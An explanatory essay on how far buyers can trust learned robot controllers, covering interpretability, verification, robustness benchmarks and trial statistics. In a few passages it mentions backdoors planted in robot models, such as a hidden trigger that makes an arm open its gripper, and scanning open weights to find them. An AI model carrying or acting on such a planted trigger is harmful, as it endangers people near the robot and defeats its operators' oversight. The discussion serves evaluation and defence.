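# Trusting learned robot controllers that cannot be fully inspected

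## Programmed and learned robot controllers

A robot's controller is the part that turns sensor readings and instructions into movements. For decades engineers have written controllers as program code, choosing the positions, speeds and force limits themselves, and a buyer who doubted what a robot would do could have someone read the program. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes most robots as still pre-programmed, or steered remotely by people, for narrow and repetitive sequences. A growing number have a learned controller, which is a neural network trained on data or by trial and error. Such a network contains millions or billions of numbers, called weights, and nobody can tell from reading them what the robot will do in every situation.

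A company that wants to buy one of these robots therefore needs a reason to rely on a machine whose controller nobody can read in full. That reason might be test results, barriers that limit what the machine can do, or confidence in the firm that made it. The risks include accidents and also backdoors, which are behaviours that somebody planted on purpose and that stay hidden until a chosen signal appears. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, argue that current robot regulations are a poor fit for highly autonomous systems that keep learning, because such systems are hard to test with the usual safety methods.

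The strength of each of these grounds for trust depends on how the controller works and how much of the robot it controls. A robot arm that moves metal parts from a bin to a tray illustrates both.

### The arm with a rule-based controller

Suppose first that an engineer writes the controller. She breaks the job into states: wait, move above the bin, descend, grip, lift, move to the tray, release. Each state has a target, usually a set of coordinates, and a condition for leaving it. The arm leaves "descend" when the gripper is, say, 5 millimetres above the part, and it leaves "grip" when the force sensor in the fingers reads more than 10 newtons. If the reading stays below that for a second, the program returns to "move above the bin" and tries the next position. After each release, a counter goes up by one and selects the next slot in the tray. A light barrier, which is a row of beams, runs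 across the open side of the work cell. When anything breaks a beam, the arm stops, whatever state the program is in.

If the parts lie jumbled in the bin, fixed coordinates do not work, so the engineer adds a camera and a routine that finds the outline of a part and calculates coordinates from it. The program becomes longer but is still the same kind of program.

When the arm does something odd, the engineer can trace the cause. The arm went to slot 7 because the counter stood at 7, and it went back to the bin because the force reading was 8 newtons, below the threshold of 10. She can name the state, the line of code and the sensor value, and she can change one number and predict the effect. The arm can still be unreliable, since a badly chosen threshold will make it drop parts all day, but a person can find and correct the cause of each movement.

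The drawback of programmed controllers is inflexibility. If a new part has a different shape, the engineer has to adjust her thresholds, and more complicated machines need more states. *Introducing Helix 02*, from the humanoid-robot company Figure, describes the traditional way of making a robot walk and handle objects as a chain of separate controllers (walk, stop, stabilise, reach, grasp, walk again) with slow and brittle handoffs between them.

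### The same arm with a vision-language-action model

Now suppose the arm runs on a vision-language-action model, or VLA, a network that takes camera images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs robot movements. The engineer types "move the parts from the bin to the tray" instead of writing states.

In each cycle, the network receives the current camera images, the instruction, and the arm's own state, such as its joint angles. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write the controller as π(Aₜ | oₜ), the probability of a sequence of upcoming movements Aₜ given the inputs oₜ at time t. At this stage, the engineer can save the images and the instruction and look at them afterwards.

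The network then converts patches of the images and pieces of the instruction into long lists of numbers. In *ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an experimental system built on a very large model, each list has 5,120 entries. Successive layers multiply these lists by the weights and mix them, so the word "tray" can alter the influence of the part of the picture where the tray is. The causes of the movement are all in this arithmetic, but the engineer can point to very little because they are spread over an enormous number of multiplications, none of which has a name like "grip". Researchers have partial methods for tracing an output back through a network, but nothing as direct as a line number in a program.

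What comes out is numerical again. For a typical arm, as Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttackVLA*, define it, one movement is seven numbers: three for the change in position, three for the change in rotation, and one for the gripper, from 0 (open) to 1 (closed). VLAs produce these numbers in different ways. OpenVLA, an open model from 2024, divides the range of each number into 256 steps and picks one, much as a language model picks the next word. Many newer systems use flow matching. During training, the developer takes a recorded run of movements A and some random noise ε and blends them:

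A^τ = (1 − τ)ε + τA, with τ between 0 and 1.

The network learns to output A − ε, the direction that leads from the noise to the recorded movement. In use, it starts from fresh noise and takes a few steps (four in ScaleVLA) in the direction it computes to produce a usable sequence of movements. Because the starting noise is random, the same picture can lead to slightly different movements each time.

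The arm then carries out this run of movements, which roboticists call an action chunk. In one of the ScaleVLA tests, a chunk held 16 movements. The robot executed eight of them, and then the network received new images and computed the next chunk. The engineer can read the seven numbers of each movement and see that the arm went 3 millimetres left with the gripper open. She can investigate why it went left only by experiment, for instance by covering the tray and running the arm again.

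There is also no slot counter and no record that the arm is in the state "lift". Most VLAs, according to Kadam and Parsa, receive only the present moment as input, so whether the arm moves toward the bin or the tray depends on what the current image shows, such as a part between the fingers. There may be no rule about people either. If no hand ever appeared in the bin during training, the training did not directly determine what the arm does when one appears.

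### Where the weights come from

Weights start out as random numbers. A training program feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the recorded answer, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. Robot developers usually start with a base model, a general model already trained on images and text from the web, often by another company, and train it further to control a robot.

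Much of the further training uses demonstrations. Li and colleagues describe a demonstration as an instruction with a sequence of images and a sequence of actions. For the bin-to-tray arm, a worker might steer the arm through the job fifty times by remote control while a computer records each run. Adapting a capable model to a new robot can take few examples, typically under 200 for a new two-armed robot, according to Parada. Building the capable model takes far more. Developers trained π0, an influential VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, on about 10,000 hours of robot data. Because remote steering is slow and expensive, some developers now add film of people using their hands. NVIDIA reports that going from 1,000 to 20,000 hours of such film more than doubled average task completion for its GR00T models.

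Part of a learned controller's ability comes from its base model, and ScaleVLA gives the clearest measure of how much. Yu and colleagues froze the base model's weights, trained only a separate action network on robot demonstrations, and compared base models from 2 billion to 552 billion weights. On one set of simulated tasks, the largest base model reached 87.8% success with ten demonstrations per task, while a 2-billion-weight model reached 85.6% with fifty. When a real two-armed robot had to plug in a charger, the large model succeeded in nine trials out of ten and the small one in four. Ten trials is a small sample, but the simulated results also favor the larger model. A buyer who examined every demonstration used to train such a robot would still not see where a good part of its ability came from, or what else the base model had learned.

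Reinforcement learning takes the robot's behaviour a step further from human examples. The controller tries actions, each outcome receives a score, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. An arm that earned a point for each part in the tray might well learn a quick flick of the wrist that no worker had demonstrated. Kadam and Parsa describe RECAP, a method that trains a network on demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and expert corrections. The network's inputs also include a measure of how much better than expected each action turned out. On the hardest test tasks, which included folding laundry and making espresso, RECAP more than doubled the robot's output and roughly halved its failure rate.

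### One network to plan, another to move

In many current systems, a language model that also accepts images interprets the request and plans, and a second network moves the robot. In Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, for example, a reasoning model splits a task into steps, directs the vision-language-action (VLA) model to carry them out and tracks progress. The planner can also be a general-purpose model. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), which describes an entry to a simulated housework competition, reports that the final system used an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for 14 tasks, because that agent could solve some tasks that the purpose-trained controller could not.

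The way the planner communicates with the network below it matters to the buyer. In some designs, the planner outputs text, such as "put the part in the tray". This gives the engineer a log of which subtask was under way when the arm moved, restoring a little of the information she had with a written program. In other designs, such as GR00T N1, the planner passes on only lists of numbers, which no one can read as a sentence.

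Figure's humanoid system belongs to the second group and uses learned control even for balance and contact. Helix 02, which the company presented in early 2026, has three layers. The top layer interprets scenes and language. The middle layer turns camera images, touch and joint positions into target positions for the whole body 200 times a second. The bottom layer handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second. For this layer, Figure replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++ with a network of 10 million weights. The company trained the network entirely in simulation on more than 1,000 hours of human motion data, with over 200,000 simulated environments running in parallel. Nobody could have known all of the old code, but an engineer could search it to find the line that shifted the robot's weight.

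In one of Figure's demonstrations, a robot picks metal pieces out of a cluttered box from the company's own factory, which is the first half of the bin-to-tray job. It is hard to judge how dependable the demonstrated skills are. The Decoder's *figure ai shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* points out that the company gave no error rates for its main kitchen demonstration and did not say how many attempts the footage took.

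### Most robots mix written and learned parts

Few real machines are purely programmed or purely learned. Ordinary code converts a VLA's seven numbers into joint angles and enforces speed limits, and firmware in the motor drives regulates the electric current. The light barrier and the emergency stop normally act through their own circuit. They form a safety layer, a separate and simpler system that checks or overrides the controller's commands.

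| Layer | Its job in the bin-to-tray arm | Usual kind | What an engineer can point to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Splits "empty the bin" into subtasks | Learned, or a written list of states | A subtask or state, if the planner outputs one |
| Movement model | Turns images and a subtask into short movements | Learned | Saved inputs and output numbers |
| Motion control | Converts movements into joint angles, enforces limits | Written | A line of code or a limit value |
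| Motor firmware | Regulates current in each motor | Written | A parameter |
| Safety layer | Stops the arm when a beam breaks | Written or wired | The signal that caused the stop |

The boundary between learned control and written code varies between robots. CMU's *System Implementation*, a project page from Carnegie Mellon University, describes a robot whose learned model outputs only an object's location and the points from which to approach it. A conventional motion planner, which is written code, then works out the path of the arms. In Helix 02, by contrast, learned control extends down to balance. A buyer therefore learns much more from hearing which layers are learned, and whether a written layer can overrule them, than from hearing that a robot "uses AI".

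### Robot models in late 2026

The networks that move robots are mostly small compared with those behind chatbots. Kadam and Parsa find that most of the recent VLAs have between 3 and 7 billion weights, while a newer group has fewer than 1 billion and runs on consumer graphics cards. The sizes below come from their survey, from Yu and colleagues and, for Helix, from Curiosity's model catalogue entry *Figure Helix (Figure 02)*.

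| Model | Developer | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | Hugging Face | 0.45 billion |
| GR00T N1.7 | NVIDIA | 3 billion |
| π0 | Physical Intelligence | 3.3 billion |
| OpenVLA | Academic consortium | 7 billion |
| Helix (2025 version) | Figure | About 7 billion to plan, 80 million to move |
| ScaleVLA | Galbot and Chinese universities | 552 billion in the base model |

These models stay in use for some time after release. π0.5, the successor to π0, came out in 2025, and *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* still calls it a widely used base for further training. Gemini Robotics 2.5 is among the newest models. Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) introduced it on 10 November as Google DeepMind's most capable VLA. A report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), gives its success rate at handling car parts on a Mercedes-Benz production line as 96%. That task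 is close to the bin-to-tray job. If each part counted as one attempt, an arm with that success rate would fail on about 40 parts in every thousand.

Several of the systems in Kadam and Parsa's survey run on a remote computer and send movement commands to the robot over a network, although Google DeepMind also offers a version that runs on the robot itself. Whoever runs the remote server can change the controller's weights without anyone touching the robot.

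### The companies behind one arm

A rule-based arm may be the work of only a robot maker and the engineer who programmed the cell, but a learned controller involves more parties, each of whom can affect what the arm does.

The data supplier records or collects the demonstrations. This may be a specialist firm or a crowd of volunteers. SmolVLA, for example, was trained on 22,900 recordings from 481 community datasets. The base-model developer trains the general network. The robot maker builds the arm, writes its firmware and often does the further training. The installer sets up the cell at the customer's site, positions the light barrier, sets the speed limits and perhaps records some local demonstrations. The operator runs the arm day to day, gives it instructions and decides whether to accept updates.

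One company may fill several of these roles. Figure builds both its robots and the Helix networks, whereas Google DeepMind supplies models for robots that other firms make, such as Apptronik's Apollo 2. The buyer usually deals with a single vendor, the company that sells the robot or the model and is responsible for it. The robot's provenance includes who made each part of the machine and its model, where they made it, and what data they used. A vendor that bought its base model from another company may be unable to provide all of this information itself.

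## What can be inspected in a program and in a neural network

A buyer who asks to inspect a robot's controller may want to read its rules, for instance to find the line that sends the bin-to-tray arm back to the bin when the grip force stays below 10 newtons. The buyer may instead want proof that the controller has some property in every situation, such as never counting past the last slot in the tray, or an explanation of one action, such as why the arm went back to the bin at 10:14. Doing one of these does not accomplish the others. An engineer can explain a single movement from a log without having read the rest of the program, and a mathematician can prove a limit on a system's output without understanding why the system works.

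All of this is possible in principle with written code, but just reading the code can take a lot of work, as a dispute over Polish trains illustrates.

### Hidden rules in the Newag trains

In 2022, four Impuls trains belonging to the operator Lower Silesian Railways would not start, according to Railway Technology. They went for maintenance to an independent workshop, Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS), rather than to their manufacturer, Newag, but SPS could not get them moving either. RAILTARGET reports that when SPS coupled a working Impuls to a stranded one to tow it, the working train stopped too, and that a workshop in Szczecin had similar trouble. Newag attributed the stoppages to a "safety system" that 20,000 pages of production documentation did not mention. SPS faced a contractual penalty of several thousand złoty a day, so it hired Dragon Sector, a group of security researchers, to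 examine the software.

The computers in a train run machine code, a long series of simple instructions that software generates from the programmers' source code. The manufacturer usually keeps the source code private. Reverse engineers copy the machine code from the computers, translate it into instructions a person can follow, and work out, often by trial and error, what each stored value represents.

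Dragon Sector presented its results in December 2023. 404 Media's *Polish Hackers Repaired Trains the Manufacturer Artificially Bricked* describes the central finding, which was code in the control system that kept a train from running if its GPS tracker showed that it had spent a certain number of days in an independent company's maintenance centre. In simplified form, the rule is "if the train has been inside this area for at least this many days, do not start". The researchers also reported false fault messages and a lock that reacted to replacement parts with serial numbers the manufacturer had not approved. A sequence of button presses in the cab released the trains until a later software update removed that option. The group examined 29 trains from several operators and found locks in 24 of them.

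Newag denies that it disabled the trains. It blamed poor work by SPS and argued that nobody had proved Newag wrote the software or made the changes. It also demanded that operators take the repaired trains out of service, saying that hacked trains might be unsafe, a claim 404 Media considers unsubstantiated. When a journalist asked how Newag's own technicians had unlocked trains, the company replied that they had restored the integrity of the systems.

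Newag sued SPS and Dragon Sector in 2024. Krechetov and Savenkova's *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* reported that Newag was suing for defamation and copyright infringement, that SPS was preparing a counterclaim, and that the antitrust authority and the prosecutor's office had taken up the case. Techdirt's *Train Maker Sues Hackers For Exposing Dodgy Efforts* lists two claims, of $1.7 million and $1.36 million. The proceedings were still at an early procedural stage in May 2026, according to mBank's *Backlog pewny, pipeline obiecujący* (2026), an analysis that the Warsaw Stock Exchange commissioned. It adds that no customer had brought a claim against Newag over the alleged restrictions or cancelled a contract, and that Newag's management rates the legal and reputational risk as moderate.

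The episode shows that people can find a hidden, undocumented rule in a program. Once they find it, they can state its condition, predict which train will stop next, and check the prediction by changing one value. But routine checks missed this rule. Specialists found it by studying closed code without the manufacturer's help, and they started only after trains had failed. Reading the code also did not settle who was responsible for the rule, since Newag could still dispute who wrote it.

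### What a proof covers

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated range. For a small piece of written code, the proof can be very short. Suppose the tray has 12 slots and the arm's counter starts at 1. After each release, the program adds one to the counter, or resets it to 1 if it is at 12. The counter starts between 1 and 12 and neither branch can take it out of that range, so it will never point to a thirteenth slot. The proof depends on its assumptions, such as the number of slots. If somebody fits a ten-slot tray, the arm will drop two of every twelve parts on the table.

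A neural network is also arithmetic, so the same kind of reasoning applies to it. In many networks, each unit (or neuron) adds up its inputs, multiplied by weights, and passes the sum through the function ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which turns negative numbers into zero. Take a single neuron with two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1, and the output ReLU(2a − b). Then 2a lies between 0 and 2, and −b lies between −1 and 0. Adding these ranges gives

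−1 ≤ 2a − b ≤ 2, and therefore 0 ≤ ReLU(2a − b) ≤ 2.

The output reaches 2 when a = 1 and b = 0, so the upper limit cannot be lower. This argument covers every pair of inputs, while a million tests would have covered only a million of them.

Finding the exact maximum output gets harder with a second neuron. If that neuron computes ReLU(b − 2a) and the network outputs the sum of the two, the second neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so adding the ranges puts the total between 0 and 3. This range is correct but too loose, because the two neurons are never positive at the same time. Finding the exact maximum requires treating the cases separately. If 2a is at least b, the total is 2a − b, which is at most 2. Otherwise, the total is b − 2a, which is at most 1. The true maximum is therefore 2. Each further neuron can double the number of cases, so a network of 300 neurons could have as many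 as 2³⁰⁰, a number with 91 digits.

*Reluplex* (2017), a well-known early paper by Katz, Barrett and colleagues, analyzed networks of that size. Its method splits a neuron into cases only when the proof requires it, which it often doesn't. The researchers applied it to experimental networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 neurons and, by a count of its connections, roughly 13,000 weights. The networks took five numbers, including the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and scored five options for advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. The researchers proved, for example, that a network would never rate "clear of conflict" best when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching. They also found an input that violated another property. Even at this size, some proofs took hours.

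Verification tools have improved greatly since then. By 2025, the benchmarks of VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for such tools, included an image classifier with about 138 million weights. In that kind of benchmark, the tools only have to determine whether small changes to the pixels of a given picture can change its label. π0 has about 24 times as many weights as that classifier, and the base model of ScaleVLA has 4,000 times as many.

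VLAs are harder to verify than their number of weights alone suggests. They contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU, such as multiplying one list of computed numbers by another. With flow matching, a proof would also have to cover every possible starting noise and every step that turns the noise into movements. Such a proof would still cover only one chunk of movements. The camera image changes once the robot moves, so a proof about a whole task would also need a mathematical model of the room.

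Somebody also has to write down the property to be checked, and faster tools would not remove that obstacle. The aircraft networks had inputs with defined meanings, such as angles and speeds, so "straight ahead and approaching" can be written as a range of values. A kitchen robot's input is an image, which at 224 by 224 pixels and three colours consists of 150,528 brightness values. Nobody can state "handles the knife safely" as a formula over those values.

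A narrower requirement is that whenever a hand is within 10 centimetres of the blade, the robot's next movement must not bring the blade closer. The movement is manageable to specify because the output is only a few numbers. Specifying the hand condition is harder because it requires a formula that picks out exactly those images in which a hand is near a blade, including gloved hands, children's hands and hands half hidden by a towel. An engineer who could write that formula would have had little need to train a network to interpret images. She can use a second network to detect hands instead, but then she has proved only that the robot does not bring the blade closer when the detector reports a hand.

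The properties that people can state precisely for a VLA tend to be less interesting. A robot could satisfy "a one per cent change in brightness never shifts the movement by more than 2 millimetres" and still reliably move a knife toward someone's fingers. "The arm never exceeds 0.25 metres per second" is useful, but ordinary code can enforce a speed limit whatever the network outputs. This is one reason proofs are more promising for a safety layer than for the network itself.

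### Looking for causes inside a VLA

Explaining a particular action is less demanding than proving something about all of them. Interpretability researchers try to find out what the numbers inside a network represent and how they lead to its output. They began with language and image models and have only recently turned to robots. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), a study of the internals of VLAs, notes that the papers introducing RT-1, Diffusion Policy and ALOHA, three influential robot-learning systems of 2023, included no analysis of internal representations.

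The simplest instrument is a probe. For the bin-to-tray arm, a researcher could save the list of numbers h that some layer computes for each of a thousand images, half with the tray on the left and half with it on the right. She then fits a set of multipliers w and a constant c so that the score

s = w·h + c

is positive for "left" and negative for "right". If the score is also correct for new images, the layer contains the tray's position in a form that is easy to extract. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* used probes to examine grounding, the connection between an instruction and the things in the scene. The probes could decode it more than 99% of the time. The paper concludes that the problem arises later, in the part of the network that produces actions.

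That result shows that a network can contain the right information about what the instruction refers to and still move the arm wrongly, so finding the information inside is no evidence that the movement depends on it. To show dependence, researchers have to change the network's internal numbers and see whether the output changes.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), from the University of California, Berkeley, did this. The researchers took vectors (lists of numbers) from the feedforward blocks, which are the part of each layer that processes one position in the input at a time. They compared these vectors with the ones that the model uses for the entries in its vocabulary, and grouped those with similar meanings. Some of the groups corresponded to recognisable ideas, such as speed or a direction of movement. The researchers then strengthened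 a chosen group while the model was running. In its simplest form, such steering replaces h with

h′ = h + αv,

where v is the direction that seems to stand for "fast", say, and α sets how strongly to push. The robot's behaviour changed in real time, without any further training, which is good evidence that these directions help to cause the movements and do not merely accompany them.

Activation patching makes the same kind of test more specific. A researcher runs the arm's model on one image with two instructions, "put the part in the tray" and "put the part in the bin". She copies the internal numbers of one layer from the "tray" run into the "bin" run. If the arm now heads for the tray, that layer carried the difference between the instructions. If nothing changes, she tries another layer. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (October 2026) applied patching to the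 action-producing parts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 to find out how and where these models process changes in the wording of an instruction. The researchers knew of no earlier study that had examined this systematically at the level of internal computation. By then, developers had been basing new robots on models of this kind for more than a year.

Much remains unexplained, and some apparent explanations are unreliable. Many studies use a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that rewrites each internal list of numbers as a combination of a few "features", which people can try to name. One way to check the features is to rebuild the original list from them and measure how close the result comes. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* cites work by Grant and colleagues on five VLAs in which this check was misleading. Averaging the internal numbers over all positions in the input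 gave high reconstruction quality but destroyed information that the actions depended on. For instance, an average over every patch of the image might preserve the fact that a tray is in view but lose its location.

Suppose the arm jerks upward while someone's hand is in the bin, and the engineer has saved the images, the starting noise and all the internal numbers. She might find that the value for "up" rose sharply just before the movement, and that the jerk disappears when she lowers the value and reruns the model. By covering parts of the image one at a time, she might even establish that the hand set it off. She would then have an experimentally supported explanation of this one event. She still wouldn't know whether a gloved hand, a sleeve or a pink rag would do the same, because she has found a value that raises the arm but not all the conditions that increase it. With the written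 program she would have both, as a threshold and the sensor that feeds it. The Berkeley researchers themselves consider methods for interpreting VLAs far short of those in classical robotics, where engineers work from explicit models of motion, forces and control.

### Unread programs and open weights

One objection to saying that learned controllers cannot be inspected is that this holds networks to a standard that programs do not meet. Lower Silesian Railways ran trains on software whose rules it did not know, and most buyers of rule-based robots have never read any of the controller's code. At 200 lines an hour, a careful reviewer would need about 550 hours, or 14 working weeks, to read the 109,504 lines of C++ that Figure replaced with a network, and would have forgotten much of it by the end.

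This correctly describes what buyers do, and it is a reason not to assume that a programmed controller has been checked. But a program is still easier to inspect than a neural network. Ten reviewers can each read a tenth of a program, and one who suspects that it locks the robot based on location can search the code for coordinates. Dividing a VLA's weights among ten people would achieve nothing, because no single weight has a meaning by itself, and spending more hours reading them would not produce a list of rules. Progress in inspecting VLAs depends on better methods, and the existing ones are recent.

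Some neural networks are easier to examine than closed code. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, record every intermediate number, alter any of them and repeat the run exactly by reusing the same starting noise. This access let outsiders do patching experiments on π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. Outsiders can also scan the weights for signs of a backdoor. By contrast, Dragon Sector had to recover the trains' code from the machines before it could examine it, and then had to defend itself in court.

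This objection is strong, but it applies only to the weights that the robot runs. A robot maker that trains an open base model further produces different weights, which it may not publish. A buyer who has access to the file on the robot can compare its hash, a short code calculated from the whole file, with that of the published model. If even one weight differs, the hashes will almost certainly differ. When the model runs on the vendor's server, the buyer has no file to check and can see only the images sent out and the movements sent back.

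| What the inspector has | Reading the rules | Proving a property | Explaining one action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program's source code | Yes, given time | Often, if the property is precise | Usually, with a log |
| Only a program's machine code | Yes, after reverse engineering | Possible, but harder | Often, after reverse engineering |
| A VLA's weights | No | Narrow properties at most | Partly, by experiments on internal numbers |
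| Remote access to a VLA | No | No | Only by varying the inputs |

The claim that learned controllers cannot be inspected is therefore true only in a limited sense. People who have the weights can measure everything that a VLA computes, identify some of the quantities that drive its movements, and change the movements by changing those quantities. But nobody can yet list the conditions under which a given VLA will make a dangerous movement, or prove that there are none, and this matters more to someone who has to stand next to the robot.

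## Unexpected behaviour and what test trials can show

Because inspection cannot rule out dangerous movements, most buyers will fall back on running the robot and counting its failures. They first have to decide which failures to count. If the bin-to-tray arm drops a part on the floor, the cause could be a hardware fault, such as a finger pad that has worn smooth. It could also be an outside attack, such as a false command from an intruder on the company's network, or a backdoor, such as training the model in advance to open the gripper whenever a yellow glove comes into view. If nothing is broken and nobody has interfered, the network may have computed the wrong movement for this picture. Such a movement, which no user intended and nobody planted, is unexpected behaviour.

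The categories can overlap. A knock that turns the camera by ten degrees is a hardware problem, but the engineer can calculate how far the arm will then miss only if it runs a written program. She cannot work out in advance how a learned controller will respond to the shifted picture. The distinction still matters for testing because ordinary mistakes appear in trials about as often as the conditions that cause them, while someone who plants a backdoor can choose a trigger that testers are unlikely to include.

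### Cues that held only in training

Unexpected behaviour usually occurs because a network has learned a cue that worked in training but fails elsewhere. Suppose the tray stood on the left in all fifty demonstrations. A network that has learned "go to the tray" and one that has learned "go left" produce the same movements on those recordings. The training program measures only the error, which is equal for both, so nothing in the data favours the rule the engineer intended. The difference appears when somebody puts the tray on the right and the second network still goes left.

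In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) looked for such shortcuts in models that had scored above 90% on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks on which most VLA developers report results. LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, except for shifts in object positions too small to notice. The researchers told a model to put the salad dressing in the basket and then took the bottle away. The arm reached for where the bottle usually stood and closed its gripper on air. When they put alphabet soup there instead, the arm picked up the soup. When they replaced the instruction with "fdsgfdsgsd", the arm made almost the same movement as before.

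The researchers also moved the target object from its usual position. OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded once it was moved more than 0.2 simulator units, while the newer π0.5 kept succeeding until about 0.4. Tests of behaviour cannot prove what a network has learned internally. Zhou and colleagues call shortcuts a plausible explanation, and it is hard to think of another reason for an arm to grasp at a bottle that isn't there.

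### Changing one condition at a time

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change. The percentage of tasks completed fell unevenly, as the results for two of the models show.

| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.1 | 94.2 |
| Camera position or angle | 59.7 | 15.8 |
| Arm's starting pose | 37.2 | 6.6 |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5 | 61.0 |
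| Lighting | 85.8 | 79.6 |
| Background textures | 92.4 | 78.5 |
| Image noise | 76.7 | 79.4 |
| Object layout | 77.1 | 70.4 |

Changing the lighting did little harm to these two models, which use a wrist camera as well as one that overlooks the scene. The original OpenVLA uses only the overview camera, and its success rate fell from 76.5% to 4.4% under new lighting.

Rewording the instructions reduced success only modestly. Fei and colleagues doubted that this was a good sign, so they deleted the instruction altogether. On one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with no instruction as with one. When the researchers asked for tomato sauce in a scene where training had always involved alphabet soup, success dropped nearly to zero, because the model tended to carry out the original task. The score held steady under rewording largely because the model ignored the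 words, so a buyer who saw only that score would have mistaken a serious fault for a strength.

Newer models do better on the same test. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports a model that completes 87.8% of the changed tasks and 98.2% of the unchanged ones, and puts π0.5 about two points behind. In *RoboSeed* (2026), another model's success rate fell from 96.75% to 80.03% across 10,030 variants without extra training. These averages can still hide very low success rates under particular changes. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a model that lost at most 1.6 points to lighting, background or image noise and nothing to rewording, but succeeded in only 9.8% of tasks when the camera moved. When two objects swapped places, both models in *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) failed every trial on all five tasks.

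Researchers have also tested changes that the 2025 tests left out. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) applied 22 disturbances at three strengths to seven models, in 93,800 simulated runs. The disturbances included delayed commands, blocked views and irrelevant text added to the instruction. Success rates fell from 79–97% to 40–63%. π0.5 did best at 62.7%, and GR00T N1.7 fell from 95% to 57.4%. Disturbances that made one model fail often had little effect on another. For example, irrelevant text reduced OpenVLA-OFT to less than 1% of its normal success rate, while several other models kept more than 60% of theirs.

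In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the tasks the same and changed only the robot's set-up, such as its camera mounts, calibration and gripper pads. At the mildest of five levels, comparable to everyday drift, average success fell from 93.2% to 91.4%. It was 76.7% at the middle level and 50.9% at the highest. Extra training helped only with the kinds of fault that developers had anticipated. A version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on the LIBERO-Plus changes completed 78.7% of tasks with moved cameras, compared with 59.0% for the ordinary version, but the two versions were within two percentage points of each other on every kind of fault that the extra training had not covered.

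### Results on real robots

Tests on real robots are much smaller but show the same pattern. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reports on a robot that had to take a carrot from a moving conveyor and put it on a plate. The baseline controller succeeded in 32 of 50 trials, with 24 successes in 25 trials under familiar conditions and 8 in 25 under unfamiliar ones. On a second task, with a shuttlecock, it failed all ten trials in which the object lay in a new position. Further training raised the success rate to 17 out of 25 for the carrot task under unfamiliar conditions and 7 out of 10 for the shuttlecock in new positions.

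*Mask World Model* (2026) reports tests on four real tasks in which the tablecloth, the lighting or the colour of the objects was changed. Its own model did best of those compared, keeping 62% of its normal success. *WLA³* (2026) reports 81.9% for its model and about 66% for π0.5 over six tasks with new placements, lighting and backgrounds. The newer controllers are clearly less fragile, but a buyer who had seen only the carrot robot's score of 24 out of 25 would have badly misjudged that robot.

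### One correct answer and sixteen

A controller can also fail without any change in conditions, on the tenth or the hundredth repetition. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this for general-purpose language models, the kind that some robots use as planners. It used 136 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and three close variants of each. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a question counted as solved only if a model answered all four versions correctly four times each, the five models averaged 85.8%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, which is a concern for robots that act on camera images.

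If each answer had an independent 3% chance of being wrong, the chance of sixteen correct answers in a row would be 0.97¹⁶, or about 61%. The models did much better than that, so their errors must cluster on particular questions. A robot with the same pattern would handle most scenes well every time and a few scenes badly repeatedly, so we would learn little about other scenes by repeating a test in one.

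### The rule of three

Suppose the bin-to-tray arm has completed 300 trials without a failure. Its true failure rate may still be above zero, because an arm that fails on average once in a thousand trials will usually complete 300 without failing. We need to know how high the rate could be before such a record became implausible.

Let p be the chance of failure in each trial. The chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The convention is to reject any p that would make the observed record less than 5% likely, so the highest rate still allowed solves

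(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and therefore

p ≈ 3/n.

If a controller completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had never seen a particular complication and were tempted to tell patients there was no risk. They advise using it when n is above 30. For a robot arm, 300 trials without a failure give an upper bound of 1%. The true rate may be far lower, but these trials cannot show that.

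One failure in a hundred is tolerable if the robot drops a part, but not if it crushes someone's hand. Suppose the buyer wants evidence of fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. The same reasoning works with hours in place of trials, so the robots need to run for 3 million hours without a dangerous failure. A hundred robots running day and night would take 1,250 days, or nearly three and a half years. If one dangerous failure occurs, they need about 4.7 million hours in total.

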